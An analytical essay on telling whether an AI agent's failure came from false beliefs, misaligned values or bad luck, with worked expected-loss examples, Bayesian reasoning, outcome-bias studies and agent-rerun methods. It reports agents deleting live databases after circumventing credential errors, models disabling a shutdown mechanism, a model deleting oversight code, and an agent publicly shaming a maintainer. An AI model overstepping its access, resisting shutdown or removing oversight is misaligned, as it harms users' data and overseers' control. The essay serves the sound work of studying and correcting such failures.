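# Telling a wrong world model from wrong values or bad luck after an AI failure

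## Three explanations for a bad outcome

An AI agent is a computer program, now usually a language model with access to tools, that carries out tasks on someone's behalf by running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. When its actions end badly, attribution means assigning the outcome to one or more causes. Three possible causes come up after almost every failure. The agent may have had a false belief about its situation, pursued something other than what people wanted, or decided well and had bad luck.

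It can be hard to tell which explanation is right, even when nobody disputes the facts. In April 2026 a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude deleted the live database of the company PocketOS. According to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, the agent had run into a credential mismatch in staging (a copy of the system for trying out changes), looked for a way around it, and found an access token in an unrelated file. The company had not realised that the token could also reach the live system. When the owner asked why, the agent replied, "I guessed instead of verifying." An agent that thought the deletion was harmless could have given that reply, but so could one that registered a real risk to the customers' data and gave it little weight.

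### Choice by expected loss

An agent's world model is what it believes about its situation and the effects of its actions, including the probabilities it assigns. Its values, or objective, are the weights it uses to rank outcomes, regardless of what anyone told it to want. Training can leave a model with a goal that nobody wrote down, which the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls goal misgeneralisation. A misspecified objective is a written or trained goal that ranks outcomes differently from how the people it should serve would rank them. An action is anything the agent can choose to do, including waiting, and an outcome is what then happens, which depends partly on things outside the agent's control.

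The standard way to connect these is expected loss. For each action, list the possible outcomes, multiply the loss from each by its probability, and add up the results:

expected loss of action *a* = sum over outcomes *o* of P(*o* given *a*) × L(*o*)

The probabilities P come from the world model and the losses L from the values. The agent takes the action with the lowest expected loss, calculated from P and L. A decision is right if it has the lowest expected loss under the true probabilities and the right values. Bad luck is a bad outcome of a right decision.

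Few language models calculate this sum explicitly, so the formula is best read as describing how an agent chooses, whatever goes on inside it. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues treat motives similarly in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating why a model took a bad action. They use motives as simple factors that help to explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. They also warn that a model may have no coherent, human-like motives, a concern discussed below with execution errors.

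### The database decision

Suppose an agent has to change the structure of a database that people are using. It can run the change now or wait for a backup. On the owners' scale for comparing delay with damage, waiting is a loss of 20, destroying the data is a loss of 1,000, and a successful change is no loss. The agent runs the change now if the expected loss from doing so is below 20. With the owners' figures, that means the risk of destroying the data must be below 2%.

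Three agents face this choice. All of them run the change, and all of them lose the data.

The sound agent correctly believes that the risk is 1%. It computes an expected loss of 1% × 1,000 = 10, which is less than 20, so it goes ahead. The bad outcome is bad luck, and if the agent faced the same choice with the same information, it should go ahead again.

The misinformed agent also believes that the risk is 1%, but for this database the real risk is 10%. It too computes an expected loss of 10, but the real expected loss was 100, so it should have waited. An incident in July 2026 looks like an extreme version of this. A coding agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook the production environment for the test environment and destroyed the database, as Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. An agent that believes it is working on test data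 will estimate the risk to real data as near zero.

The reckless agent correctly estimates the risk at 10%, but it weights the loss of the data at 100, while the owners weight it at 1,000. Its expected loss is therefore 10% × 100, which is again 10.

| Agent | Believed risk | True risk | Agent's weight on losing the data | Expected loss as computed | Expected loss at the true risk and the owners' weight |
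|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1% | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Misinformed | 1% | 10% | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Reckless | 10% | 10% | 100 | 10 | 100 |

The sound agent and the misinformed one hold the same belief and the same weights, and they do the same arithmetic. An engineer with a complete, accurate readout of both would find no difference, because the difference lies in the databases. To tell bad luck from a false belief, an overseer (the person or body that judges the agent's conduct and can correct it) has to look beyond the agent and find out how often changes like this one destroy data.

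Studying the true risk can't distinguish the misinformed agent from the reckless one, because both faced a database with a true risk of 10% and both made a decision that the owners would reject. The misinformed agent got the probability wrong, while the reckless agent gave too little weight to the harm. To tell which error occurred, the overseer has to study the agent itself.

A given change to a given database will either destroy the data or not, so a "true risk" of 10% means that one in ten similar changes to similar databases goes wrong. Someone has to decide which cases count as similar. Most tokens that a company creates for routine work may be harmless, while the token in the PocketOS case could reach the live system every time. An overseer who knows the token's permissions will estimate a far higher risk than an agent that has never looked them up. Whether to blame the agent's belief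 or its lack of information depends on what it could easily have found out. The PocketOS agent, by its own account, had not checked whether the volume it deleted was shared between environments.

### Execution errors, combined causes and the overseer's share

All three agents act on their own calculations, but an agent can also fail to do so. It might believe that the risk is 10%, weight the loss at 1,000, compute an expected loss of 100, conclude that it should wait, and then issue the command anyway. Or it might mean to run the change on a test copy and name the live database by mistake. Each is an execution error, an action that does not follow from the agent's own beliefs and values. People make such errors through inattention. Language models may also make them for stranger reasons. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues describe the possibility of a "split-brained" model, which has a belief at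 one point in its text and lacks it at another, or in which one circuit drives an action while a different circuit represents a negative judgement of it. There may be no single answer to what such a model believed, and a gap between its beliefs and actions is to be expected.

Causes can also combine. Suppose an agent puts the risk at 5% when it is 10%, and weights the loss at 300 when it should be 1,000. It computes an expected loss of 15 and runs the change. It would have waited if either error had been corrected, because the expected loss would have been 30 with the right risk or 50 with the right weight. Both errors were necessary for the loss, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause.

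The overseer's job is harder when either fault alone is enough to cause the failure. An agent that puts the risk at 1% when it is 10%, and gives the loss too low a weight of 100, computes an expected loss of 1. Correcting either fault alone raises the figure to 10, which is still below 20, so the agent still runs the change. An overseer who fixes only the false belief will see the same failure again. Luck also plays a part, even when the decision was plainly wrong. At a risk of 10%, the misinformed agent and the reckless agent would each have avoided the loss nine times out of ten.

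Some errors behind a bad outcome are the overseer's. Suppose the owners write "finish this tonight, whatever happens", and the agent reasonably infers that a delay would be a loss of 150 to them. It correctly puts the risk of losing the data at 10% and the value of the data at 1,000. The expected loss from running the change is therefore 100, which is less than 150, so the agent runs it. Only the figure for the delay was wrong, and the agent inferred it from the owners' instruction.

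Singh, Kroiz and colleagues collect several cases of this sort. In one, models working through mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, although their instructions told them to allow the shutdown. Investigators traced this behaviour, which looked like self-preservation, to confusion over whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. The behaviour disappeared once they made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority.

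An overseer can also make an agent's error do far more damage. In the PocketOS case, TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the owner blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The hosting company, Railway, let a single call erase a storage volume without confirmation, and the backups were on that same volume. This explains why the company lost its backups too, but not why the agent decided to delete anything. An overseer's error is therefore best treated as a separate question, asked alongside the one about the agent: where did the wrong number come from, and why did so much depend on it?

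### Mistakes and misalignment

Researchers at AI companies often use a two-way division instead. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort the risks of advanced AI by the kind of defence each one needs. Two of their categories concern the conduct of the system itself. Misalignment is when an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent. A mistake is when the system did not know that its outputs would lead to harm that the developers did not intend. For example, an agent running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues use a shorter version based on the user's intent rather than the developers'. An action is misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent, and a mistake if it caused harm without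 realising it.

Much depends on the word "know", which Shah and colleagues use very broadly. They ask whether the harm had an intrinsic reason, meaning a factor that the system could in principle predict and that must therefore be present in the system or its training. The factor counts if researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it, even if the system can't put it into words. An extrinsic reason lies in the surroundings. If a system jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral, and nobody told the system about the funeral, the reason is extrinsic and the joke is a mistake. Shah and colleagues conclude that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment on particular inputs, but that assessing mistakes requires looking at the setting in which the model works. This resembles the lesson of the database agents.

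Even so, the two divisions do not match. The sound agent did not know that the change would destroy the data, so its case counts as a mistake, even though it did nothing wrong.

The misinformed agent's failure could be a mistake or misalignment, depending on where its 1% estimate came from. If nobody told it about a fault in this particular database, the reason is extrinsic and it made a mistake. If training rewarded it for quick work and so left it believing that such changes are safe, Shah and colleagues would call the failure misalignment. Their example is a trading system that is rewarded in training for making money and penalised only when it is caught insider trading. It may end up "honestly" believing that its trades are legitimate. Under the three-way division, both versions of the misinformed agent's failure count as false beliefs.

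The reckless agent is harder to classify. Its weight of 100 is internal to it, so its action is misalignment by the intrinsic test. By the shorter definition, the answer depends on whether the agent knew that the owners would have said 1,000. If it didn't, it went against their wishes without realising it, which counts as a mistake even though its values are just as wrong.

In a similar real case, Anthropic investigated overly aggressive actions by its model Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of an overzealous drive to complete the user's goals, strong enough to outweigh the riskiness of the actions. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues list this among the benign explanations. It is benign in that the model was not working against anyone, but it is still the reckless agent's error of giving too much weight to finishing the job and too little to what might go wrong.

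The same error can be any size. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) uses the term "catastrophic underweighting" for agents that assign much less disvalue to some kinds of human disempowerment than they should. Thorstad doubts that existing arguments show such agents are coming, and points out that if "misaligned" refers to goals, even a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned. By that definition, the reckless agent was misaligned before it saw the database. Other writers use the word only for behaviour, so a faulty weight counts only once it produces something unintended.

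These mismatches come from a difference in purpose. Shah and colleagues say that they drew up their areas to group harms with similar defences, and that the areas overlap and leave gaps. Defence depends heavily on whether an agent knows that it is acting against its overseers, since an agent that knows may hide what it is doing. To repair the agent, the overseer needs to know which number was wrong.

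### A remedy for each cause

If the misinformed agent learns that the true risk is 10%, it computes an expected loss of 100 and waits. The same information doesn't change the reckless agent's decision, because it already believed the risk was 10%. It needs a different weight on the loss, which means changing its objective or its training. Even with perfect knowledge of every database, it would run any change with a risk below 20%, while the owners' limit is 2%. The sound agent needs no repair. If an overseer responds to the bad outcome by training it always to wait, its average loss will rise from 10 to 20 per decision. The useful fix for execution errors is a check between the decision and the command, such as a step that confirms the name of the database.

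A repair aimed at the wrong cause may even appear to work. The overseer could get the misinformed agent to wait by raising its weight on lost data above 2,000, since 1% of anything more than 2,000 exceeds 20. But the agent would still hold its false belief, and it would also wait at every database where the risk really is 1%.

Shah and colleagues' lists of defences follow the same logic. Mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, so the first defence is to make systems more capable. Developers can also keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes, deploy it in stages, and use "shields", which verify that an action is safe before the system takes it. The proposed defences against misalignment are better oversight during training, backed by monitoring and access controls that treat the AI as an untrusted insider.

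Singh, Kroiz and colleagues illustrate why the explanation matters with a company that catches its model deleting oversight code, which monitors the model's own actions. The deleted code looks the same whether the model was confused or deliberately subversive. If the model was confused and removed the code to make the system respond faster, a cheap, simple text filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the deletion was deliberate subversion, the model will find a way around the filter, and the company needs much sturdier and more expensive protection.

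A model like the reckless agent would fall between the two. It does not oppose oversight, so an approval step might well stop it. But an agent with a strong enough drive to finish can also look for a way past an obstacle, as the PocketOS agent did when its credentials failed. An overseer who has ruled out subversion therefore cannot yet assume that the filter is safe.

Some safeguards help whatever the cause of the failure. After an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode in which the agent cannot touch live code (Fortune, 2025). In the database decision, separation lowers the probability of a loss and rollback lowers its size. If rollback cut the loss from a failed change from 1,000 to 100, the expected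 loss at a 10% risk would be 10, and running the change would be the right decision for both the misinformed agent and the reckless one, although the first would still be misinformed and the second still reckless. This protection depends on the rollback working, and in the July 2026 case that Antipov describes, the backups saved only part of the data.

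## What a single bad outcome can show

Even when the log shows that an agent ran the change that deleted a database, the loss is weaker evidence about the agent's character than it seems.

### The screening-off argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The agent's beliefs and values affect the outcome only through what the agent does.
2. The overseer knows what the agent did.
3. The overseer knows the true state of the world, as far as it bears on the outcome.

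If all three hold, the outcome gives the overseer no further information about the agent's beliefs or values. Suppose the overseer knows that the agent ran the change and that the true risk was 10%. The chance of losing the data was 10% whether the agent was misinformed or reckless, so the loss is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

In symbols, let W be the world model, V the values, A the action, S the true state of the world and O the outcome. The first premise is then

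P(O given A, S, W, V) = P(O given A, S)

and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, turns it into

P(W, V given A, S, O) = P(W, V given A, S).

Philosophers of science say that the action and the state "screen off" the outcome from the beliefs and values behind the action, so once the action and the state are known, the outcome gives no further evidence about those beliefs and values. This conclusion depends on premises that could each be false.

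The first premise fails if the agent's beliefs can affect the outcome other than through its commands. Suppose a monitor reads the agent's reasoning and blocks any command whose reasoning mentions a risk above 2%. The reckless agent writes down its correct estimate of 10%, so the monitor blocks its command. The misinformed agent writes down 1%, and its command is allowed. A loss would then be evidence that the agent was misinformed rather than reckless. The overseer can restore the premise by counting the reasoning text as part of what the agent did.

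The second premise often fails when an agent keeps acting after the first step. Suppose one in five changes to databases like this one produces a warning partway through, and half of those destroy the data, so the true risk is still 10%. The misinformed agent expects a warning only 2% of the time, but both agents know that a warning means a 50% chance of losing the data. Both count abandoning a half-finished change as a loss of 150, because someone has to repair the tables. When the warning appears, the misinformed agent stops, because its expected loss from continuing is 50% × 1,000 = 500. The reckless agent carries on because it counts losing the data as a loss of only 100, which makes its expected loss 50% × 100 = 50.

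In this version only the reckless agent ever loses the data, so an overseer who knows just that the agent started the change can learn about its values from the loss. An overseer with the full log already knows that the agent carried on past a warning, and learns nothing more about its values from the loss. The action therefore has to include every step the agent took. In the PocketOS case it includes the agent's search for a way around the credential mismatch, which is better evidence of how the agent weighs obstacles against risks than the size of the damage is.

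Overseers can rely on the third premise least often, because they seldom know the true risk, and a loss is evidence that it was high. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, a set of experiments on how people judge other people's decisions, Baron and Hershey (1988) distinguish relevant information that only the decider has, that only the judge has, and that both have. When the decider knew something that the judge doesn't, a bad outcome can properly affect the judge's verdict, because the judge may infer from it that the decider faced a higher risk than the judge had assumed.

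If the judge has seen the decision, a loss can be evidence about the agent's values, which qualifies Baron and Hershey's claim that outcomes reveal nothing about the decider's utilities, or values. A loss makes it more probable that the risk was high, and an agent that went ahead at a high risk must have either misjudged the risk or cared too little about it. The loss therefore makes both a false belief and wrong values more probable, but the judge can't use it to tell them apart.

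### The most that one loss can prove

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another, by how many times more probable the evidence is under the first than under the second. Suppose the outcome had probability *p* under the explanation that the agent decided well and had bad luck. Its probability under any rival explanation is at most 1, so the likelihood ratio in favour of a rival is at most 1/*p*.

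In the database decision, a sound agent had a 1% chance of losing the data, so the loss can favour a rival explanation by at most a factor of 100. Only an explanation that made the loss certain would reach that limit, such as an agent that thought it was wiping a test copy while connected to the live system. The misinformed agent and the reckless agent each had a 10% chance of losing the data, so the loss favours each of them over the sound agent by a factor of 10. If the sound agent's chance had been 25%, the limit would have been a factor of 4, however bad the damage.

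The real ratio may be far below this limit. A sound agent would be very unlikely to lose this data at exactly 3.14 in the morning, but so would the other two agents, so the time doesn't help tell them apart. In the statistician Ronald Fisher's significance tests, a result counts as evidence against a hypothesis when it is improbable enough under that hypothesis. The encyclopedia entry *Statistics, Foundations of* points out that a low probability is not enough, because some alternative must also make the result more probable. An overseer who says "a competent agent would almost never do this" therefore also needs an explanation under which the outcome was more likely.

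### The database decision after one loss

To draw a conclusion from a likelihood ratio, the overseer also needs a prior, the probability of each explanation before the outcome is known. Suppose experience with similar agents gives 70% for a sound decision, 20% for a false belief and 10% for wrong values. These figures leave out execution errors and combined causes for simplicity. Now suppose 1,000 agents in those proportions each run the change once.

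| Explanation | Agents | Chance of a loss | Expected losses | Share of all losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound decision | 700 | 1% | 7 | 19% |
| False belief | 200 | 10% | 20 | 54% |
| Wrong values | 100 | 10% | 10 | 27% |

The last column gives the probability of each explanation after one loss. The sound account has fallen from 70% to 19%, so the overseer has good reason to suspect the agent. But a false belief is still twice as probable as wrong values, as it was before the loss. A larger loss or a second loss of the same kind would not change this ratio, since both explanations predict such losses equally well.

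The result depends heavily on the prior. An overseer who began 95% confident in the sound account would still give it 66% after the loss. With a likelihood ratio of 10, the sound account remains more probable if its prior was above about 91%.

Good outcomes are much weaker evidence. A sound agent avoids a loss 99% of the time and a faulty one 90% of the time, so a loss-free run is only about 1.1 times as likely from a sound agent. The loss was 10 times as likely from a faulty agent, so the overseer needs 25 loss-free runs, with a combined factor of 10.8, to roughly cancel it. This assumes that the runs are independent and that the risk stays at 1% or 10% throughout. After those runs, a false belief is still twice as probable as wrong values.

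The table also shows that an overseer who investigates only failures would miss 270 of the 300 faulty agents, because those 270 kept the data safe on this occasion. As Baron and Hershey remark, people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well.

### Outcome bias

An overseer who doesn't know the true risk of a decision is right to count a loss against the agent. But if the overseer already knows the risk, the loss adds no information and should not affect how they judge the decision. People find it difficult to ignore the result in such cases, and their tendency to judge by it anyway is called outcome bias.

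In the first of their five experiments, Baron and Hershey asked 20 undergraduates to rate 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but killed 8% of patients. The same students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. Across all the matched pairs, success added 0.70 to the rating. The experimenters asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

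The other experiments ruled out other explanations. In the second, 41 students also rated the importance of arguments for and against each decision. Baron and Hershey suspected that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating. They found some sign of this for decisions made by physicians but none for decisions made by patients, so a shift in attention could not explain the whole effect.

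In medical cases, students might suspect that the doctor knew something more, so the third experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. One man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also rated the choice to take the $200 lower if they learned that the gamble would have paid off.

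The last two experiments are closer to an overseer's position, because they concern whether to trust the decider in future. In the fourth, students were told that someone else performed the operations, and they predicted how competent the physician would be. Bad results lowered their predictions, even among students who said that results were irrelevant. In the fifth, 111 students said whether they would let another student choose card decks for them. The other student first picked a deck with an unknown mix of red and black cards, then an ordinary one. After two wins, 13 students became more willing to delegate and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the student who lost had made the better decisions, since losing with the unknown deck is a reason to switch and winning with it is a reason to stay.

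The first experiment was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 participants, found the effect again.

Researchers have disagreed about how often judging by results is a mistake outside the laboratory. Hershey and Baron argued in 1992 that other studies of the practice had not shown it to be a bias. Lipshitz replied in *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995) that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without first settling whether doing so is a bias. For an overseer, the answer depends on the third premise. Marking the agent down is reasonable while the true risk is unknown, but becomes a bias once someone has established that the risk was 1%.

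An overseer who estimates the risk after a loss is likely to set it too high, and so to conclude that the AI held a false belief when it did not. Baron and Hershey describe earlier work on this error, called hindsight bias, by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. He told people how a story had ended and asked them to estimate what probability others would have given that ending without knowing it. Their estimates were too high. It is safer to use a figure from other databases, or one that somebody wrote down before the change.

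### The optimizer's curse

Overseers can also go wrong by treating a result worse than the agent predicted as a sign that the agent was careless or shaded its figures to get the job done. An agent that picks the best-looking of several options should expect the result to fall short of its estimate on average, even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

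Suppose the agent has two scripts that could carry out the database change. Each has a true expected loss of 10, and the agent's estimate for each is equally likely to be 5 or 15. It picks the script with the lower estimate. At least one estimate is 5 three-quarters of the time, so the average estimate for the chosen script is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 15 = 7.5. The true expected loss is still 10, so the agent will do worse than it expected by 2.5 on average, even though its estimates for both scripts are unbiased.

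The effect grows with the number of options. Smith and Winkler consider options whose true values are all zero, with independent estimates whose random errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates is 0.85 on average, and the highest of ten is 1.54. The effect shrinks when one option really is better than the rest, since the agent is then more likely to choose it because it is better. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the original paper put the average disappointment at 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this to 0.54 after finding an error in their simulation, so the effect shrinks less than they first reported. It also shrinks when the errors tend to go the same way for every option, and it would disappear if the estimates for both scripts were always off by the same amount in the same direction.

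In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2019) proves that if estimates are unbiased, the option with the highest estimate will not, on average, turn out better than estimated. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best option. That difference averages zero for the best option because the estimates are unbiased, so it averages zero or more for the chosen option.

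The optimizer's curse is still a fault in the agent's world model. On average, the agent underestimates the expected loss of the script it chooses, and it could have corrected for this. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation about options of that kind, which moves unusually attractive estimates closer to that expectation. An agent that knows such scripts usually have an expected loss of about 10 should raise an estimate of 5. Ben-Haim notes that this removes the curse but asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. A loss larger than the agent estimated is not by itself evidence that the agent wanted something different from what its owners wanted.

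### How long a track record takes

When each outcome is weak evidence, it can take a surprisingly large number of them to reach a conclusion. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how many elections it would take to tell a skilled forecaster from a pundit who flips a coin. To make the task as easy as possible, they assumed that the forecaster's skill never changes and that elections are independent of one another.

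A forecaster who is right 75% of the time has only a 37.5% chance of beating a pundit who is right half the time on the first election, since the forecaster must be right and the pundit wrong. The forecaster needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of having the better record. A forecaster who is right 55% of the time needs 2,236 years. Two good forecasters are even harder to tell apart. If a candidate's true chance of winning is 89% every time, a forecaster who always says 89% needs 2,588 years to be reliably ahead of one who always says 85%.

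A short record can also make either of two similarly accurate methods look better. Forecasts based on polls came closer to the result in the 2008 and 2012 elections, while forecasts based on the economy and the incumbent's record came closer in 2016 and 2020. Over the four elections, their average errors were almost the same.

It might seem that the 50 states provide 50 tests at every election. Grimmer and colleagues explain why they don't. If a forecaster's errors in different states have a correlation of ρ, then the variance of its measured accuracy after *T* elections in *N* states is

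σ²(1 − ρ)/(*N* × *T*) + σ²ρ/*T*

where σ² is the variance of a single result. Adding states shrinks the first term but leaves the second untouched. The same formula applies to an agent that runs one faulty script on 50 databases in a night. If the correlation between the results is 0.5, those 50 results are worth about as much as two independent ones. An overseer who counts 50 failures has greatly overestimated the evidence.

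AI agents are in one way easier to study than elections, because an overseer can rerun an agent in a copy of the same situation, or check its stated probabilities against hundreds of results, without waiting four years for each. People outside the company that runs the agent usually can't do either.

### Incidents known only from public reports

Outsiders often have only a screenshot and a description of the damage. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) studied such material on a large scale in *Scheming in the wild*. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but they also counted behaviour that was only misaligned or only covert. One language model picked out 183,420 possibly relevant posts from about 3.4 million on the social network X. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the strength of the evidence in each from 0 to 9.

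The scale largely compares explanations. A post scores 3 if an ordinary error, a user's misunderstanding or another innocent explanation is at least as plausible as scheming. It scores 4 if such an explanation merely remains plausible, and 5 if the innocent explanations are less plausible than one involving scheming. Only posts scoring at least 5 counted as incidents. The model had instructions to pick the lower of two scores when it was unsure, and to "default to mundane error" when it doubted whether something was scheming or a mistake.

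After merging duplicates, including 112 posts about a single case in which an agent deleted a user's emails, Shaffer Shane and colleagues were left with 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. To check the scoring, two human reviewers rated 52 posts. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the reviewers scored 0.70 with each other, and the model scored 0.77 with their combined verdict. This is good evidence that the model read the posts much as experts would, but they could both be wrong about the agents, since the experts saw only the same posts.

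The highest score went to an agent that published a blog post shaming a volunteer who had rejected its proposed change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not ask for this. Other agents in the collection did more damage. One destroyed a live system holding two and a half years of student work, and another caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that the more severe harms may be better explained by limited ability, such as misreading an instruction or failing to foresee a consequence. The screening-off argument gives reason to expect this, because the matplotlib agent's sequence of actions was evidence about its aims in a way that the size of a loss is not.

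Defaulting to ordinary error is reasonable because mistakes are common, screenshots leave out context, and users can misread what they see. A cautious count is also harder to dismiss. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while the number of posts passing the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. Even so, Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use of agents or changes in what people report could have caused the rise. They have no count of the interactions in which nothing went wrong, and they think many incidents go unreported. They are like an overseer who sees some of the 37 losses in the table above and never learns that there were 1,000 agents.

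After one loss in the database decision, a false belief is twice as probable as wrong values, so an overseer who has to guess should guess a false belief. If the agent was reckless, correcting its estimate of the risk will not change its behavior, and the wrong guess will add 80 to the owners' expected loss on each decision (100 instead of the 20 for waiting) until somebody reviews the diagnosis.

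The errors also add up across cases. If 30 failures each have a one-in-three chance of coming from wrong values, an overseer who classifies them all as ordinary errors will record no cases of wrong values, when there are probably about ten. Recording the probability for each case along with the verdict would avoid this.

Blaming a false belief by default does the most harm when an agent is hiding its aims, because the overseer will excuse a deliberate act that looks like a blunder. Baron and Hershey accept that judging decisions by their results is more reasonable when the people who made them have a motive to deceive others about what they knew. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect ordinary error to become a less plausible explanation for some kinds of behaviour as models grow more capable, which would make the default harder to defend. If the prior for a false belief in the database decision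 fell from 20% to 5%, while the prior for wrong values stayed at 10%, the odds would reverse. An overseer who still blamed a false belief for every bad decision would then be wrong two times out of three.

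## Repeated runs: random error and systematic error

A language model writes its output in pieces, usually drawing each one at random from the likely continuations. The same agent, given the same task and files, can therefore wait for the backup in one run and change the database without waiting in the next. This randomness in what the agent does is separate from the chance that changing the database destroys the data.

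Suppose an agent runs the change in a fraction *q* of its runs, and each change destroys the data with probability *r*. If a loss counts as 1 and a safe run as 0, the variance of the results splits into two parts:

*qr*(1 − *qr*) = *q* × *r*(1 − *r*) + *r*² × *q*(1 − *q*)

The part with *r*(1 − *r*) comes from the databases, and the part with *q*(1 − *q*) from the agent. If the agent runs the change half the time and the risk is 10%, the databases account for about 95% of the variance. An overseer who only counts losses would hardly notice that the agent's choice is effectively random. It's better to measure the two separately. Rerunning the agent from the same starting point and counting its decisions measures the agent's part, and running the same command on copies of many similar databases and counting the losses measures the databases' part.

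### What a rerun needs

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026), which presents a tool for recording and replaying agent runs, explains why running the agent again seldom repeats a failure. A model's output can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove random choice. The agent's tools read files and services that have changed since the incident, and retries change how many times each step runs. The model may have changed too, because providers alter weights and routing without notice (*NovaFabric*, 2026).

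A fair rerun therefore needs more than a transcript of the conversation. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) saves the task, the starting state, the configuration, every reply from the model and the tools, and the order of events. The recorder in *AgentRewind* (2026) also keeps a snapshot of the working files before and after each call. To rerun the PocketOS agent fairly, someone would have to rebuild the staging environment with its credential mismatch, put the stray access token back in its unrelated file, and supply a stand-in for Railway's service that accepts the same deletion call.

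With such a record, the overseer can replay the run or resample it. A replay feeds the saved replies back in order, without calling the model, to reproduce what the agent did in that run. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) uses this method to make replay deterministic even though models are not. Resampling restores the situation just before a decision and has the model generate a new reply many times, to estimate how often the agent would do the same thing.

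Resampling needs more than the recording, which covers only the path the agent took. If a resampled agent sends a request that wasn't in the original run, there is no saved reply, so the overseer needs a working copy of the service. Chawla and Koul add that a saved reply can mislead if it depended on something outside the recorded request, such as a clock or a database. They also say that any destructive tool left live should point at a sandbox, an isolated copy where it can do no harm.

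Luan and colleagues collected 536 failures on web tasks by three systems of cooperating agents, all using one model at temperature zero. Rerunning a task from the beginning reproduced the same failure in 68% of attempts. Restoring the recorded history up to the failing step and running live from there raised this to 81%. Some of the remaining variation came from the agent. In one case, three attempts with identical histories produced three different unsupported answers. Some came from the web environment. For example, Wikipedia answered a request in the original run but rejected it in the replay because of too many requests.

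Successes were no more stable. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. A successful rerun is therefore poor evidence that a fault has gone. A rerun can also reach the accepted answer without the data it needed. One system was asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, and it could not find the weather records. On a rerun it gave the accepted answer, 30%, with a note that it was relying on general historical patterns.

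The number of reruns matters as well. If an agent makes a wrong decision 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 20 reruns will all go well, and a 0.6% chance that 100 will. A failure that happens once in 10,000 runs will reach the news if enough people use the agent, but an investigator who does 100 reruns has only a 1% chance of seeing it again.

### Bias, variance and error incoherence

Once an overseer has a set of reruns, statistics offers a standard way to divide up the error. Bias is the distance between the average result and the target. Variance is the average squared distance between single results and their own average. For squared error, the two add up exactly:

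error = bias² + variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this to AI failures. They asked whether very capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing a goal that nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. Statisticians usually measure bias and variance by training a model many times over. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and varied its sampling and, for some tasks, the worked examples in its prompt. Their main measure, error incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variation between runs:

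error incoherence = variance / error

A score of 0 means the agent fails in the same way every time, and a score of 1 means its errors have no consistent part.

The measure has a surprisingly simple form when there is one task and each run either passes or fails. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, set the target at 1, and let *p* be the success rate. The average result is then *p*, and

error = 1 − *p*

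bias² = (1 − *p*)²

variance = *p*(1 − *p*)

error incoherence = *p*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*) = *p*

The error incoherence is the success rate, so on a single task it gives no more information than a count of the failures. An agent that fails 5 runs in 100 scores 0.95, and one that fails 95 scores 0.05, whatever caused the failures.

Over several tasks, the score is the average success rate, with each task weighted by its failure rate. Suppose an agent passes each of ten tasks 95% of the time and always fails an eleventh. Its score is 0.475/1.5, or about 0.32. If a better model always passes the eleventh task and performs the same on the other ten, the score rises to 0.95, even though the better model is no more erratic on any task.

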